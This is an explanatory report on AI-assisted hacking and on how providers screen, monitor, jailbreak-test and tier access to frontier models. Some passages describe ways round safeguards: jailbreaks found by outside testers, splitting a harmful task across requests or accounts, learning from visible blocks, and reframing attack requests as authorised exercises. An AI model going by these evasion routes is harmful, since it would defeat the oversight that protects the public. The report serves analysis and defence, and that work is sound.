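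The Seoul case is better evidence of what AI does for experienced hackers than for unskilled ones. The group breached roughly 30 organisations in its first year, or two or three a month. In the 44 days after its leader began using AI agents, it breached 60, or about 40 a month. Some of the increase may have come from practice or from choosing easier targets, but a change this large and sudden was probably mostly due to the agents. The group demanded 360 million won, very roughly $250,000, from 38 of its victims in total.

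In some of the most striking cases, the attacker's skill level is unknown. IBTimes UK's *'It's Not Script Kiddie Stuff'* (2026) reports that a Chinese-speaking hacker used AI agents to breach more than 100 company websites for about $50. *Korea intensifies efforts to track hackers behind bank cyberattacks* (Lee, 2026) describes AI-assisted attacks on at least five South Korean lenders that exposed customers' personal information. Police did not yet know whether one person or a group was responsible.

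### Does skill still matter?

In its September 2026 report, Anthropic says that sophisticated attacks no longer require sophisticated attackers. Several of its examples fit this claim poorly, including a Russian espionage group and two Chinese computing students, one of whom had been an intern at a security company. A French-speaking activist who took about 140,000 records from a political campaign platform had built specialised tools and exploited a previously undocumented flaw. Claude helped develop the exploit, so it is unclear how much the activist could have done alone. These cases mostly show that one person or a small team can now do the work of a large team, not that a beginner can.

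Data on more ordinary offenders support the claim better. Guru, Moix and Klein (2026), in *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats*, analysed 832 accounts that Anthropic had banned for malicious hacking activity between March 2025 and March 2026. They scored each account on its user's intent and skill, how much the model could help, and the actual or potential harm. The share of accounts at medium risk or above rose from 33% in the first half of the year to 56% in the second. Skill correlated at only 0.28 with the rest of the score, accounting for about 8% of the variation. The least skilled users used about 16 techniques on average and the most skilled about 20, according to ITPro's *Anthropic warns AI is helping lower the bar*.

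These figures need some caution because Claude graded each user's skill from their prompts and use of tools, the scores measure risk rather than successful attacks, and better detection may explain part of the rise. Most users were still preparing attacks rather than carrying them out. About 69% used Claude to develop tools such as malicious software, while only 6.5% used it to move through a network after breaking in. But Guru and colleagues saw more low- and mid-skilled users attempting live operations in the second half of the year.

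### Whether attackers or defenders gain more

Defenders can use the same models, and tests of attacks don't measure how much defenders benefit. A common argument that attackers will benefit more is based on cost. *Tipping the Scales* (2025) argues that the best AI is becoming expensive to run, so defenders may be unable to afford it for everything they have to protect, while an attacker can pick one part. If a thorough check cost $50 per system, a company with 1,000 systems would pay $50,000 to check them all, while an attacker could check ten of them for $500. The company would also have to repeat the checks whenever its systems changed.

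This argument is weaker for software that many organisations share. Mozilla can protect millions of people by searching Firefox once and fixing the flaws it finds. Software makers can also examine their own code before release, and they often get the strongest models first. Palo Alto Networks, a security company in Glasswing, said that frontier models had done the equivalent of a year's security testing in under three weeks, according to Epoch AI. Even the disappointing result for curl is good news for defenders, because it suggests that thorough searching can leave very little for a stronger model to find.

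A fix only helps people who install it. Epoch AI expects that if Mythos-level skills became widely available, organisations would have to install fixes much faster to prevent a big increase in successful attacks. Large technology companies can probably do that, but the victims in Seoul included hospitals, private schools and golf courses, which are less likely to have staff responsible for installing fixes. For the next few years, AI may well make the best-defended organisations safer while leaving small ones more exposed. Small organisations are the natural targets for an unskilled attacker who will accept any victim.

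### Why tests run ahead of known attacks

Agents can take over a simulated network for $50, but this has not led beginners to cause far more damage. The public release of GPT-5.5, which matched an early version of Mythos Preview on many tests, did not lead to a catastrophe either. Part of the reason is that public models refuse some requests and people often monitor real networks. Most people also don't want to commit crimes, and those who do still have to collect the money without getting caught.

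Known cases are also a poor measure of how many attacks there are. A victim may never learn that an attacker used AI, and AI companies can see only what happens on their own services. In the Seoul case, the group had breached about 90 organisations, but only 15 had reported damage when police announced the arrests. Beginners may be overrepresented among known offenders, because an amateur who leaves his prompts on an open server is much easier to find than a careful professional.

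Tests with active defenders would also narrow the gap. AISI plans ranges with monitoring and real-time responses to attacks. Sperisen and colleagues recommend the same, but warn that such tests cost much more and depend on how good the defenders are. An unskilled operator may do worse in them than in today's tests, because someone has to decide whether to continue or withdraw once the defenders notice the attack. If agents learn to make that decision well, the operator's skill will matter even less.

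## Screening and monitoring of ordinary users

A provider usually knows little about the person behind an ordinary account, so it has to judge them mainly by what they type. Automated systems check each request as it arrives. Other systems, and sometimes people, review stored conversations for misuse that a single message would not reveal.

### One request from start to finish

Suppose a web developer with an ordinary paid account asks Claude Fable 5.2 to look for weaknesses in an online shop's login page, then asks it to write a program that breaks in through one of them. The developer built the shop and wants proof that the weakness is real before spending a week fixing it. A thief with a copy of the page could send the same two messages.

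Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable models* explains that classifiers check every request and everything else the model reads, such as uploaded files, search results and saved memory, so they can stop a request because of text the user never typed. The developer's first request may well pass, since many other models could find the same weaknesses. The second is for an exploit, which Anthropic wants the classifiers to stop regardless of who owns the shop.

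A weaker model can answer requests that are blocked on a stronger one. When Fable 5 came out in June 2026, blocked requests about cybersecurity, biology and chemistry went to Claude Opus 4.8. With Fable 5.2, blocked cybersecurity requests still go there, but blocked biology and chemistry requests go to the newer Opus 5. In the app, a notice explains the switch, and the conversation stays on the weaker model until the user changes it back. Software developers who use the API have to set up rerouting themselves, or the request stops.

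Rerouting is less annoying than a refusal, and it gives someone with bad intentions only what they could already get from a weaker public model. A weaker model can still help them a lot, though. Claude Opus 4.6, which is older than either substitute, was one of the models that solved RAND's hacking challenges with almost no human help. Rerouting therefore protects against misuse that requires the strongest model, and the weaker model's own safeguards have to handle the rest.

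Fable can still refuse a request that passes the classifiers. It can consider the whole conversation, including any reason the user gives, but it can't check whether that reason is true. Classifiers also monitor the answer as Fable writes it and can stop it partway, which helps when an innocent-looking question leads to a dangerous answer.

Google uses a similar series of checks for Gemini 4 Argon. According to Punto Informatico's *Gemini 4 Argon*, one layer analyses the request and the conversation around it, and another looks for inputs that only seem harmless. A third monitors the model's reasoning and stops a conversation that becomes problematic.

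These checks work best when the danger is visible in one conversation. A program that encrypts files may be part of a backup tool or ransomware. Someone who asks for each component separately may never send a message that looks suspicious, and can also spread the work over several accounts or companies. Even a single request can be impossible to classify, and OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026) gives "find vulnerabilities in my code" as an example.

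An attacker can also learn from a visible block where the filter is. Some of Fable 5's safeguards originally worked without informing the user, and Anthropic made them visible after complaints. According to *Anthropic makes Fable 5's invisible safeguards visible after backlash*, the company warned that this would make them easier to work around, so it would have to accept more false alarms for a while. Anthropic also charges for some requests that it blocks before any answer appears, including those about biology, to make coordinated attacks on the safeguards more expensive. It doesn't charge for blocked hacking requests, where false alarms are more common.

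### Where to draw the line

Anthropic sorts requests about cybersecurity into four categories, and published examples of each after Fable 5's launch.

| Category | Examples | What Fable 5's classifiers should do |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited | Ransomware, other malicious software, sabotage of power or water systems | Block everything |
| High-risk dual use | Authorised break-in tests, writing exploits, finding flaws that other public models can't find | Block, until Anthropic can limit access to people it trusts |
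| Low-risk dual use | Scanning public systems, finding flaws that other tools already find | Allow many requests but block a large share |
| Benign | Debugging, installing fixes, investigating an attack | Allow |

The third row contains most of what Anthropic calls the safety margin. Anthropic sets its classifier to block many requests that are probably harmless, because a classifier that blocked only clearly dangerous-looking requests would miss those in which the danger was slightly disguised. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) says the company made this margin much larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier model. The margin also limits the damage from a small jailbreak, because a user who gets just past the boundary reaches mostly harmless material.

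In biology, the margin initially covered nearly the whole subject. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) explains that good and bad uses can be very hard to tell apart. For example, makers of live vaccines have to grow the germ they want to protect people from, and the blood-pressure drug captopril came out of research on toxic components of snake venom. Anthropic estimated that waiting for a more precise classifier would have delayed Fable 5's release by weeks or months for everyone, including the many users who never ask about biology.

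In August, Anthropic rewrote the rules for what the classifier blocks, consulted experts and retrained it. In the company's tests, biology requests then triggered about 85% fewer switches to a weaker model. Fable 5 could now explain a blood test or help a doctor with clinical work, but requests about virology, toxicology and molecular design still went to Opus 5. Anthropic says it verified that the new classifier still generally catches harmful requests. That is reassuring, but much less precise than the 85% figure, which measures convenience for users and not safety.

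### How well the safeguards work

A safeguard can miss a plainly dangerous request, fail when someone deliberately tries to get around it, or block harmless work. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) treats the first two failures separately, as coverage and adversarial robustness, and assesses each for hacking and for weapons. The distinction is useful because a filter that recognises every plainly worded dangerous request may still be easy to bypass.

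Punto Informatico reports that in Google's tests, Gemini 4 Argon refused dangerous requests, such as those for exploits or biological weapons, and blocked more prompts about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear topics than earlier Gemini models did. The increase could mean that the model catches more dangerous requests, turns away more students, or both.

xAI's *Grok 4.20 Model Card* (2026) reports that the model refused almost all harmful requests in chat, even when they included jailbreaks. The test used ready-made, single-message jailbreaks, so it is weaker evidence of how the model responds to a user who adapts their approach over a long conversation.

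Fable 5 underwent more varied tests before its release. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reports that the model complied with none of the harmful hacking requests one outside partner sent, with and without 30 publicly known jailbreak techniques. Outside researchers also spent more than 1,000 hours competing for rewards without finding a universal jailbreak, one that makes a model behave as if it had no safeguards. In the model's system card, Anthropic concluded that breaking the model's hacking safeguards was "extremely difficult (though not impossible)".

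Outside testers have still found ways past the screening. After one such report in June, Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocks the reported technique more than 99% of the time. It also blocks harmless requests more often during ordinary coding and debugging, which slightly inconveniences every user to prevent abuse by perhaps a handful.

The severity of a gap in safeguards depends on what it lets an attacker do. Anthropic has proposed a five-level scale, from 0 to 4, that considers how far a jailbreak takes an attacker beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it works for, how much effort it takes to use and how easy it is to learn about. Under this draft, getting a model to find the Log4Shell software flaw would have been severe in December 2021, when no tool could find it, but would score zero today because every scanner detects it. Uplift is defined by the same comparison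 with existing tools, which means a count of jailbreaks is nearly useless without their severity.

By August, Anthropic had found no evidence of a critical-level jailbreak of Fable 5.1. The company both built and graded its safeguards, but it has also let outsiders attack them. One of these, Britain's AISI, made progress towards a universal jailbreak of Fable 5 in a short first round of testing. The safeguards probably stop nearly all casual attempts by beginners, but they offer much less assurance against a skilled team with months to work.

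### Patterns across conversations

A provider can detect some misuse only by comparing many requests. For example, hundreds of slightly different versions of a blocked request show that someone is attacking the filter, though each looks like just another failed attempt on its own. According to Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models*, espionage and extortion campaigns can also stay hidden until the company's systems examine many requests together. Anthropic therefore keeps prompts and answers from its strongest models for 30 days.

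Automated systems search these records and flag suspicious activity. By default, Anthropic's staff can't read stored conversations, but a small group of approved reviewers can get access to one that has been flagged. A reviewer can use context that a classifier looking at one message doesn't have. If the web developer's other conversations are about stock levels and refunds for the same shop, the request for an exploit looks much less worrying.

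However, reviewers see only what the systems flag, and only on their own company's service. Because of the 30-day limit, someone who spreads a project over a year leaves at most a month of it on record, unless an earlier flag preserved more. Review also comes after the model has answered. That may be early enough to interrupt an extortion campaign that lasts several weeks, but it may be too late to stop an attack as fast as AISI's quickest run on its hardest practice network, which took just over five hours.

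If the reviewer concludes that the user has broken the rules, Anthropic can warn them or suspend or close their account. Suspending or closing the account stops further help, but the user keeps any programs they have saved and may try again with a new account or a different company.

### Ten offenders in a million accounts

Even an accurate detection system will mostly flag innocent people if serious offenders are rare. Suppose a provider has a million accounts, ten of which are malicious, and its system flags 95% of malicious accounts and 0.1% of innocent ones. On average, it will flag 9.5 of the malicious accounts and about 1,000 innocent ones, so fewer than one flag in a hundred will be correct (9.5 ÷ 1,009.5 = 0.94%).

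Bayes' rule, which describes how evidence changes odds, gives the same result. Before the check, the odds that a given account is malicious are 10 to 999,990, or about 1 to 100,000. A flag multiplies those odds by the detection rate divided by the false-alarm rate (0.95 ÷ 0.001 = 950). A flag is therefore strong evidence, but it raises the odds to only about 1 to 105.

Catching all ten offenders would barely change this, because the 1,000 false alarms would remain. Reducing false alarms or adding a second check would help far more. Suppose a second system reviews each flagged account's whole month of activity, confirms 90% of the malicious accounts it receives and wrongly confirms 2% of the innocent ones.

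| Checks | Malicious accounts flagged | Innocent accounts flagged | Share of flags that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| First check alone | 9.5 | 1,000 | 0.9% |
| First check with a tenth of the false alarms | 9.5 | 100 | 8.7% |
| First check, then a second with independent errors | 8.6 | 20 | 30% |
| First check, then a second that repeats many of its mistakes | 8.6 | 300 | 2.8% |

The second check wrongly clears about one real offender but makes human review practical. At half an hour per account, one person could review the remaining 29 accounts in two working days, compared with about three months for the original 1,010. In the last row, the second check wrongly confirms 30% of the innocent accounts, perhaps because both systems react to the same technical words. Two classifiers trained on similar examples may have this problem, so a second check should use different evidence if possible.

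At ChatGPT's scale of more than 900 million weekly users, the same rates would produce 900,000 false alarms after the first check and 18,000 after an independent second one. A real provider also doesn't know how many malicious accounts it has, and the ones its systems never flag are the hardest to count.

The right response to a flag depends on how likely the flag is to be correct. When fewer than one in a hundred flagged accounts is malicious, suspending them all would be indefensible, but sending a single request to a weaker model does little harm. It therefore makes sense to reroute requests on weak evidence and close accounts only after further checks.

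### Bans, appeals and reports

Anthropic publishes its enforcement totals twice a year. The figures below come from Anthropic (2025) and Anthropic (2026).

| | January–June 2025 | July–December 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Banned accounts | 690,000 | 1.45 million |
| Appeals | 35,000 | 52,000 |
| Bans overturned on appeal | 1,000 | 1,700 |
| Items reported to NCMEC | 613 | 5,005 |

In both periods, about 3% of appeals succeeded. In the second, Anthropic overturned 0.12% of all bans, but this is a poor estimate of how many were mistaken, because most banned users never appealed. If those who didn't appeal were wrongly banned as often as those who did, there would have been about 47,000 mistakes in six months. The real number is probably lower, since wrongly banned users have more reason to appeal. This assumes that Anthropic usually recognises its errors.

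These totals are also a poor measure of how many users are dangerous, because Anthropic can ban an account for breaking any of its terms, including the rules on which countries it serves. The study by Guru and colleagues covered 832 accounts banned for malicious hacking over roughly the same year. Even if the true number of such bans were ten times as high, they would make up less than half a percent of the total.

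Anthropic's reports of child sexual abuse material to the US National Center for Missing & Exploited Children (NCMEC) rose eightfold from the first half of the year to the second. In the first half, Anthropic compared uploads with known images. By the second, it was also using classifiers, which can recognise new images. The rise may therefore reflect better detection more than a change in what people uploaded.

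### Businesses that can't leave records

Some businesses can't easily let an AI company keep their data. A bank may have to control who sees its clients' information, and a law firm has to protect confidential advice. Providers have long offered such customers zero data retention, which means they keep neither prompts nor answers after processing a request. Classifiers still check each request, but the provider can't later look for patterns across past requests.

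In June 2026, Anthropic withdrew this option for Fable and Mythos models, even for customers who use them through Amazon, Google or Microsoft. Nothing changed for personal accounts, because Anthropic already kept their conversations. After businesses objected, Anthropic brought back an exemption. Its *Covered Models* says eligible customers can temporarily use Fable without retention for their own internal work, though the live classifiers still apply and Anthropic can withdraw the arrangement.

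The intended replacement is Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, which lets the customer keep the records in its own cloud storage, encrypted with its own keys. According to Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers*, Anthropic's automated systems search recent activity for signs of serious misuse or stolen passwords. They send any flags directly to the customer, whose own staff investigate, and no Anthropic employee has to read anything. Eight members of a group that includes the security chiefs of the largest US banks spent months working with Anthropic to help define what a bank would need, according to Help Net Security's *Anthropic's Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud*.

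Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026) reports that OpenAI says it can safely serve its most advanced models to businesses without keeping their data. Its system, Private Safety Processing, looks for patterns across related requests. The records stay either with the customer or on OpenAI's computers, where they are encrypted with keys that only the customer holds. OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) says the company receives only a limited signal, such as the type and severity of the suspected misuse, which it can use to decide whether to act. A customer who disagrees can share the conversation. OpenAI does keep images flagged as possible child abuse for human review, because the law requires it to report such material.

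Both systems should work well against a dishonest employee or a thief using a stolen password, since the customer wants to catch them too. They are weaker when the customer is the offender. Anthropic's flags would then go to the offender. OpenAI would at least get an alert, but its staff couldn't read the conversation to check whether the alarm was false, as the base-rate calculation suggests many would be. Limiting these systems to established businesses reduces the problem, because a bank is much less likely than a newly registered company to be a front for an attacker. OpenAI was still testing its system with early customers in August, and Anthropic planned to introduce its own in stages from the autumn.

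### The privacy objection

Neither arrangement applies to personal accounts, so ordinary users have the strongest privacy objection. A provider stores millions of people's conversations to find a few offenders, and people tell chatbots about their health, marriages and employers. A coding agent may also send the provider large parts of a company's unpublished software. Thieves can steal stored records, and courts can demand them. The 30 days are also a minimum, because Anthropic keeps material for longer if it is flagged or the law requires it.

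Anthropic protects the data mainly by limiting who can read it and recording every access in a log that reviewers can't alter. It also says it won't train models on data kept under the 30-day rule. Anthropic received no government requests for user data in the first half of 2025, but that was before its user base grew and before it had models this dangerous, so that may change.

In the base-rate example, reviewers who opened every account flagged by the first check would read the conversations of about 100 innocent people for each offender. An independent second check would reduce that to two or three. An automated check before human review therefore protects privacy as well as saving work. Retaining some data seems justified for models that could help with mass-casualty weapons, since providers can't find the patterns that reveal a careful offender in data they have deleted. That argument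 is much weaker for ordinary models, and Anthropic has left its business customers' existing terms for those models unchanged.

### When filters block legitimate work

Complaints about Fable 5's filters began almost immediately. Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables* noted that examples of the biology and hacking filters triggering were already spreading online. In *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, the commentator Zvi called the range of biology questions that sent users to the weaker model sometimes comically broad, though he still considered Fable the best model available. Anthropic acknowledged that many users found the safeguards too broad.

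At launch, Anthropic reported that the classifiers triggered in fewer than 5% of sessions, but the burden falls unevenly across users. If one session in 20 is about biology or security, a 5% rate could mean that all of those sessions are rerouted and no others are. Fable 5 initially blocked almost all biology, so biologists were probably rerouted nearly every time they asked about their work. A novelist could use the model for months without noticing the filters.

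False alarms seem less common in other areas. Fable 5's system card reports very low rates of refusing harmless requests on topics such as users' wellbeing and political bias. In hacking, Anthropic says Fable 5.1 stopped fewer harmless requests than Fable 5 at launch but was still more likely to block a request than Opus 5 was. Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Opus 5* says the company also uses signals of an account's trustworthiness for Opus. Using these signals could spare long-standing customers some false alarms, but it may also give offenders a reason to build up or steal accounts with a good history.

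Blocking useful work can also make people less safe. If an engineer can't get help finding a flaw, a criminal may find it first, and people could die if a vaccine is delayed. Most users lose little when they are blocked, because the substitute model is very capable. Professionals whose daily work looks like an attack or a weapons project lose much more. Better classifiers can help them only up to a point, so providers have begun to loosen safeguards for users they have vetted. However, Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* (2026) warns that even approved security professionals may still have some permitted work blocked.

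## Access tiers and limited releases

With access tiers, a provider keeps strict safeguards for the public and loosens them for people whose identity and work it has checked.

In February 2019, OpenAI held back the full version of GPT-2, an early text generator, because it feared that people would use it to mass-produce fake news and spam. It released progressively larger versions over the following months and the full one in November. In 2020, it offered the successor, GPT-3, only through an API, at first to people it admitted from a waiting list. The researcher Toby Shevlane named this approach "structured access" in a 2022 paper. The developer lets people use a model through an interface that limits what they can do, instead of giving them copies.

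Those early controls mostly determined who could use a model, while current programmes also limit how much the same model will do for each customer.

### Withholding, filtering and retraining

A provider can release a model only to chosen customers. Outsiders then have no model to jailbreak, but the public also loses the model's harmless uses. When Anthropic withheld Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026 over worries about hacking, accountants and novelists couldn't use it either.

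Filtering leaves the model available but uses classifiers to screen its inputs or outputs. A provider can loosen the filter for some accounts without changing the model. However, the model's own trained refusals remain when the filter is off.

To change those, the provider has to train a more permissive version. OpenAI did this with its general model, GPT-5.6 Sol, to make GPT-5.6-Cyber, which it also trained to do some security work better. Of the three, a permissive version is the most useful to a professional, but also the most dangerous if someone steals the account, because little is left to stop the thief.

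A provider can also share a model's results without giving users direct access to the model. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) argues that direct access poses the greatest risk because a malicious user can steer the model. In Claude Security, the company's code-scanning product, Mythos 5 searches a customer's code and returns a list of flaws with suggested fixes, but the customer cannot ask it for an exploit. This lowers the risk considerably but doesn't remove it, since a list of unfixed flaws is valuable to a criminal even without exploits.

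### The programmes in late 2026

All three leading American developers now run programmes for security work, and OpenAI runs two for biology.

| Programme | Who may apply | What it opens | Main limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Project Glasswing | Organisations that protect critical software and infrastructure | Mythos models | Strict security requirements |
| Anthropic, Defense Access | Organisations and individuals | Incident response, malware analysis, checking whether flaws are real | No default limit on users |
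| Anthropic, Red Team Access | Organisations | Authorised break-in tests, writing exploits and attack tools | 75 users |
| Anthropic, Specialized Access | Organisations that test critical systems such as power grids | Attack tests on those systems, research on the most severe techniques | 25 users |
| OpenAI, Daybreak Blue | Organisations and individuals | Fewer refusals from several general models, for defensive work | Standard safeguards on Astra, no specialised hacking models |
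| OpenAI, Daybreak Red | Organisations | GPT-5.6-Cyber, and fewer refusals from Astra | Separate approval for GPT-6 Cyber |
| Google, Fairwind | Governments, infrastructure operators, technology platforms and other vetted partners | Gemini models for security work, and a tool that fixes code | Internal security teams only |
| OpenAI, biology research access | Organisations | General models for legitimate biology | Only the uses in the approved application |
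| OpenAI, GPT-Rosalind | Organisations | A specialised life-science model | Approved users in secure environments |

Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program had a single level of access until October 6, 2026. It now has three tiers: Defense Access, Red Team Access and Specialized Access. Every tier includes Mythos as well as the Opus and Sonnet models. No tier permits mass destruction of data or devices, attacks that knock services offline, physical damage, extortion, election interference or anything requested with stated malicious intent. Approval for security work does not change the biology safeguards.

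A web developer who wants to confirm a weakness in an online shop's login page would probably need only Defense Access, which covers checking flaws. Anthropic aims to decide these applications in two days. If the shop belonged to a client, the developer would need a separate approval to do security work for customers. A firm hired to break into clients' systems would apply for Red Team Access. Anthropic aims to decide those applications in two weeks but is currently missing that target because of high demand. Specialized Access has no target because Anthropic reviews each application in depth with the US government. Applicants must explain what they can't do with Red Team Access.

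Every administrator of the customer's account counts towards the seat limit, and an organisation that exceeds the limit loses the looser safeguards everywhere until it has reduced its number of users. A bank with 200 professional hackers would have to choose 75 of them to receive seats.

OpenAI leaves Daybreak off, even for approved customers, until an administrator enables it for particular people or projects. Users of its coding app then turn on reduced refusals when they need them. This is a sensible precaution because an engineer approved for security work spends most of the day on tasks that don't need reduced refusals. Individuals can apply only for Blue.

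Google DeepMind's *Fairwind Program* lists the riskier work that partners may do: authorised attack simulations, reverse engineering of software, and malware analysis. Google checks applicants' security history and ethical record, and partners can't share or resell access. According to *Proactive cyber defense for governments and enterprises* (Flynn, 2026), the programme began on September 2, 2026, and has more than 650 partners.

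A Google executive quoted in Infosecurity Magazine's *Google Favors General-Purpose Gemini Models Over Cybersecurity‑Specific AI* had earlier said not to expect a different version of Gemini for cybersecurity. By July 21, however, Google DeepMind (2026) had announced Gemini 3.5 Flash Cyber for governments and trusted partners, and Fairwind started with its successor, 3.8 Flash Cyber. These models appeal partly because they are small and can check a lot of code cheaply.

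OpenAI's biology programmes are open only to organisations. *Request Trusted Access for Biology Research* covers the company's general models and permits work such as vaccine development, public health and supervised teaching. Customers must report suspected misuse within 24 hours. GPT-Rosalind is a separate model for drug discovery and related research. *Introducing GPT‑Rosalind for life sciences research* (2026) says that customers must do legitimate research with a clear public benefit, have controls against misuse and limit access to approved users. OpenAI opened the model to American companies on April 16 and to eligible organisations worldwide on September 11.

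An independent security researcher can get looser safeguards from two companies, while an independent biologist has no equivalent route at OpenAI. That difference seems reasonable because amateurs have long found and reported software flaws, often for rewards, whereas most legitimate work with dangerous germs happens in institutions that already have safety officers. The worst outcome in biology is also harder to reverse than a hacked network.

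### What OpenAI's completion test measured

OpenAI introduced the two Daybreak tiers on August 10, 2026, along with a test of how much each one unlocks. The test measures how often a model answers requests for help with advanced attack techniques, such as getting past a login, gaining extra privileges on a computer or combining several flaws into one attack. OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) calls this the Advanced Cybersecurity Completion Rate.

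GPT-5.6 Sol with its ordinary safeguards completed 1.5% of the requests. It completed 2.0% with Daybreak Blue, which removes the filters around the model. GPT-5.5-Cyber, an older permissive model, completed 57.3%, and GPT-5.6-Cyber completed 95.0%.

Out of every 1,000 requests like these, Sol would answer 15 with the filters on and 20 with them off. The model itself refused the other 980. A company that got Blue approval in August would therefore still not have had an unrestricted model for the most sensitive work. OpenAI had to retrain the model to change that.

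The filters may be strong even if removing them makes little difference, because the model may refuse most of the same requests itself. If, for example, the filters alone would stop 90% of these requests and the model alone would refuse 98%, removing the filters would let through at most two more requests in 100. The filters would matter a great deal if a jailbreak switched off the model's refusals. To measure the filters' strength, OpenAI would have to run GPT-5.6-Cyber, which refuses very little, with the ordinary filters on, but it published no such result.

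Sol itself complied with 2.0% of the requests, and the filters apparently blocked a quarter of those (0.5 ÷ 2.0). But OpenAI's announcement doesn't give the number of requests, and if there were only a few hundred, the half-point difference would be just one or two of them. The test is also weak evidence of how the filters affect the everyday work that Blue is for, such as analysing malware or investigating a break-in. They may cause far more trouble there, because the model itself doesn't refuse to help.

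A high completion rate doesn't show that a model is skilled, because a model that answers every request with a broken program could score 100%. GPT-5.6-Cyber completed about 48 times as many requests as Sol did under Blue, but the differences on tests of ability were much smaller and less consistent.

- GPT-5.6-Cyber did better at turning known flaws into working exploits in a test called ExploitGym, and at finding new flaws and judging how serious they were.
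- Sol did better at finding flaws and writing them up, which OpenAI attributes to the other model's shorter and less detailed reports.
- Sol also did better on ExploitBench, a harder test of exploit writing in which more of the target's defences stay on. The gap narrowed when both models had twice as many turns.

OpenAI rated both models High, but not Critical, for hacking capability. The permissive training mainly made an already capable model less likely to refuse requests.

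Under Blue, Sol refused nearly all direct requests for advanced attack help, yet it wrote exploits well enough to win one of the tests. The most likely explanation is that a benchmark, unlike a bare request for an attack tool, looks like an authorised exercise. If so, the model's refusals depend heavily on how the task is presented, which a patient attacker can change. The remaining filters and account monitoring would then have to catch the harmful requests that the model doesn't refuse.

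### How limited releases widened in 2026

Access to Mythos began with a small group and widened in steps. Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* reports that organisations spent two months lobbying Anthropic for Mythos Preview and the company extended access to more than 200 companies and governments in early June. On June 9, nine weeks after the first announcement, the public got Fable 5, a model of the same class with strict filters. In August, Anthropic added Mythos 5 to Claude Security for large business customers and began working with security companies to build it into their products. Since October 6, individual researchers on a paid plan have been able to apply for Mythos through Defense Access.

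Access went from a handpicked list to an online application open to individual bug hunters in six months. Anthropic could move this quickly partly because it no longer had to choose between releasing the whole model and withholding it. It could give the public most of the ability through Fable and use the tiers to control access to the part that worried it.

OpenAI's Astra reached the public faster. OpenAI warned on August 7 that the model might have reached the Critical level for hacking, and it used the delay partly to strengthen the model's refusals. In OpenAI's tests of hacking jailbreaks, Astra refused 91.5% of requests, while GPT-5.6 Sol refused 59%. The release began on September 3, less than four weeks after the warning, with selected organisations in Daybreak. According to Notebookcheck, Plus subscribers had access one day later, but only in ChatGPT's tools for coding and longer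 jobs. Using Astra in the ordinary chat window required a more expensive plan.

Access to Astra's full hacking ability has widened much more slowly. OpenAI said before the release that a small group of testers would get it first and that Daybreak Blue customers would follow. In late November, Blue customers still had Astra with standard safeguards, and only Red customers had the version with looser safeguards. The same was true of its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra.

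Google announced Gemini 4 Argon around the start of October and first gave its own teams and Fairwind partners a version without safeguards against hacking. Paid API customers and subscribers to its most expensive consumer plan were to get access next, according to *Google says Gemini 4 Argon can find and patch critical software flaws* (Zorz, 2026). Google was still adjusting the safeguards with feedback from early testers, so the limited release also served as a trial of the public version. Gemini 4 has since reached the public.

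All three companies chose these delays themselves, although the US government briefly forced Anthropic to suspend Mythos and Fable in June (Hürriyet Daily News, *Google restricts access to new AI model over safety concerns*). Specialised hacking models are still the most restricted. When OpenAI introduced GPT-6 Cyber on November 5, only a few approved customers could use it (Shao, 2026, *OpenAI debuts new cybersecurity-focused AI model amid growing alarm*).

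### The case for a head start

Anthropic designed Glasswing to give defenders time to find and fix flaws before similar models became generally available or reached criminals. Google makes the same case for Fairwind, and Flynn calls this interval an "adaptation window". Attackers and defenders look for the same flaws, and once a defender has fixed one, an attacker with an equally good model can't use that flaw against anyone who has installed the fix.

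A longer interval gives companies time to fix more flaws. Suppose a company's software has 1,000 flaws that only the new model can find, and the company fixes a tenth of those remaining each week. About 390 would be left after nine weeks, the time between Mythos Preview and Fable 5, and about 65 after six months. Real progress is less steady because companies fix the easy flaws first, and 65 flaws may still be enough for a skilled attacker. But an attacker often has to combine several flaws, so removing most of them makes many attacks impossible.

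Early users have found serious security flaws. OpenAI's researchers used GPT-5.6-Cyber to find two previously unknown flaws in the part of the Chrome browser that runs web pages' code. An attacker could have combined them to get past one of the browser's defences. OpenAI reported the flaws, and Google fixed the problem. Zorz reports that Argon found a critical flaw that earlier frontier models had missed. The flaw was in software used by hospitals worldwide and exposed sensitive personal information.

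But defenders need a head start to fix flaws as well as find them. OpenAI also reported more than 400 flaws in the core of one popular operating system that could give an attacker greater control of a computer, and somebody has to check and fix each one. Google didn't say whether anyone had fixed the flaw in the hospital software. A published fix also shows attackers where the flaw was, which puts anyone slow to install it at greater risk. If the maintainers can't keep up, giving more people the model will uncover more flaws without making software much safer.

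The length of the defenders' head start also depends on when competitors release comparable models. By May, GPT-5.5, a public model, had matched the first version of Mythos Preview on AISI's simulated company network, though GPT-5.5's safeguards limited what criminals could do with it. The head start ends when criminals can use a comparable model freely, whether through a jailbreak, a stolen account or a download. Nobody can know that date in advance, so a company has to guess how much time its delay will give defenders.

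Even so, the argument is strong for widely used software. A few hundred organisations maintain programs that billions of people depend on, and giving them the model first makes everyone else wait only a few weeks or months. The argument is weaker for an ordinary company, which may gain little from early access if it has no one to act on the results.

### Companies choose the winners

Access to the best models is now a competitive advantage in the security industry, and Axios objects that two AI companies decide who gets it. A security firm without access may lose customers to one that has it, even if its staff are better. The AI companies also have a commercial interest in who gets access. Anthropic, for example, sells Claude Security while deciding which other security companies may build products on Mythos. Axios points out that limited access also lets the companies earn money from models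 they think are too dangerous for the public, at a time when they are considering selling shares on the stock market.

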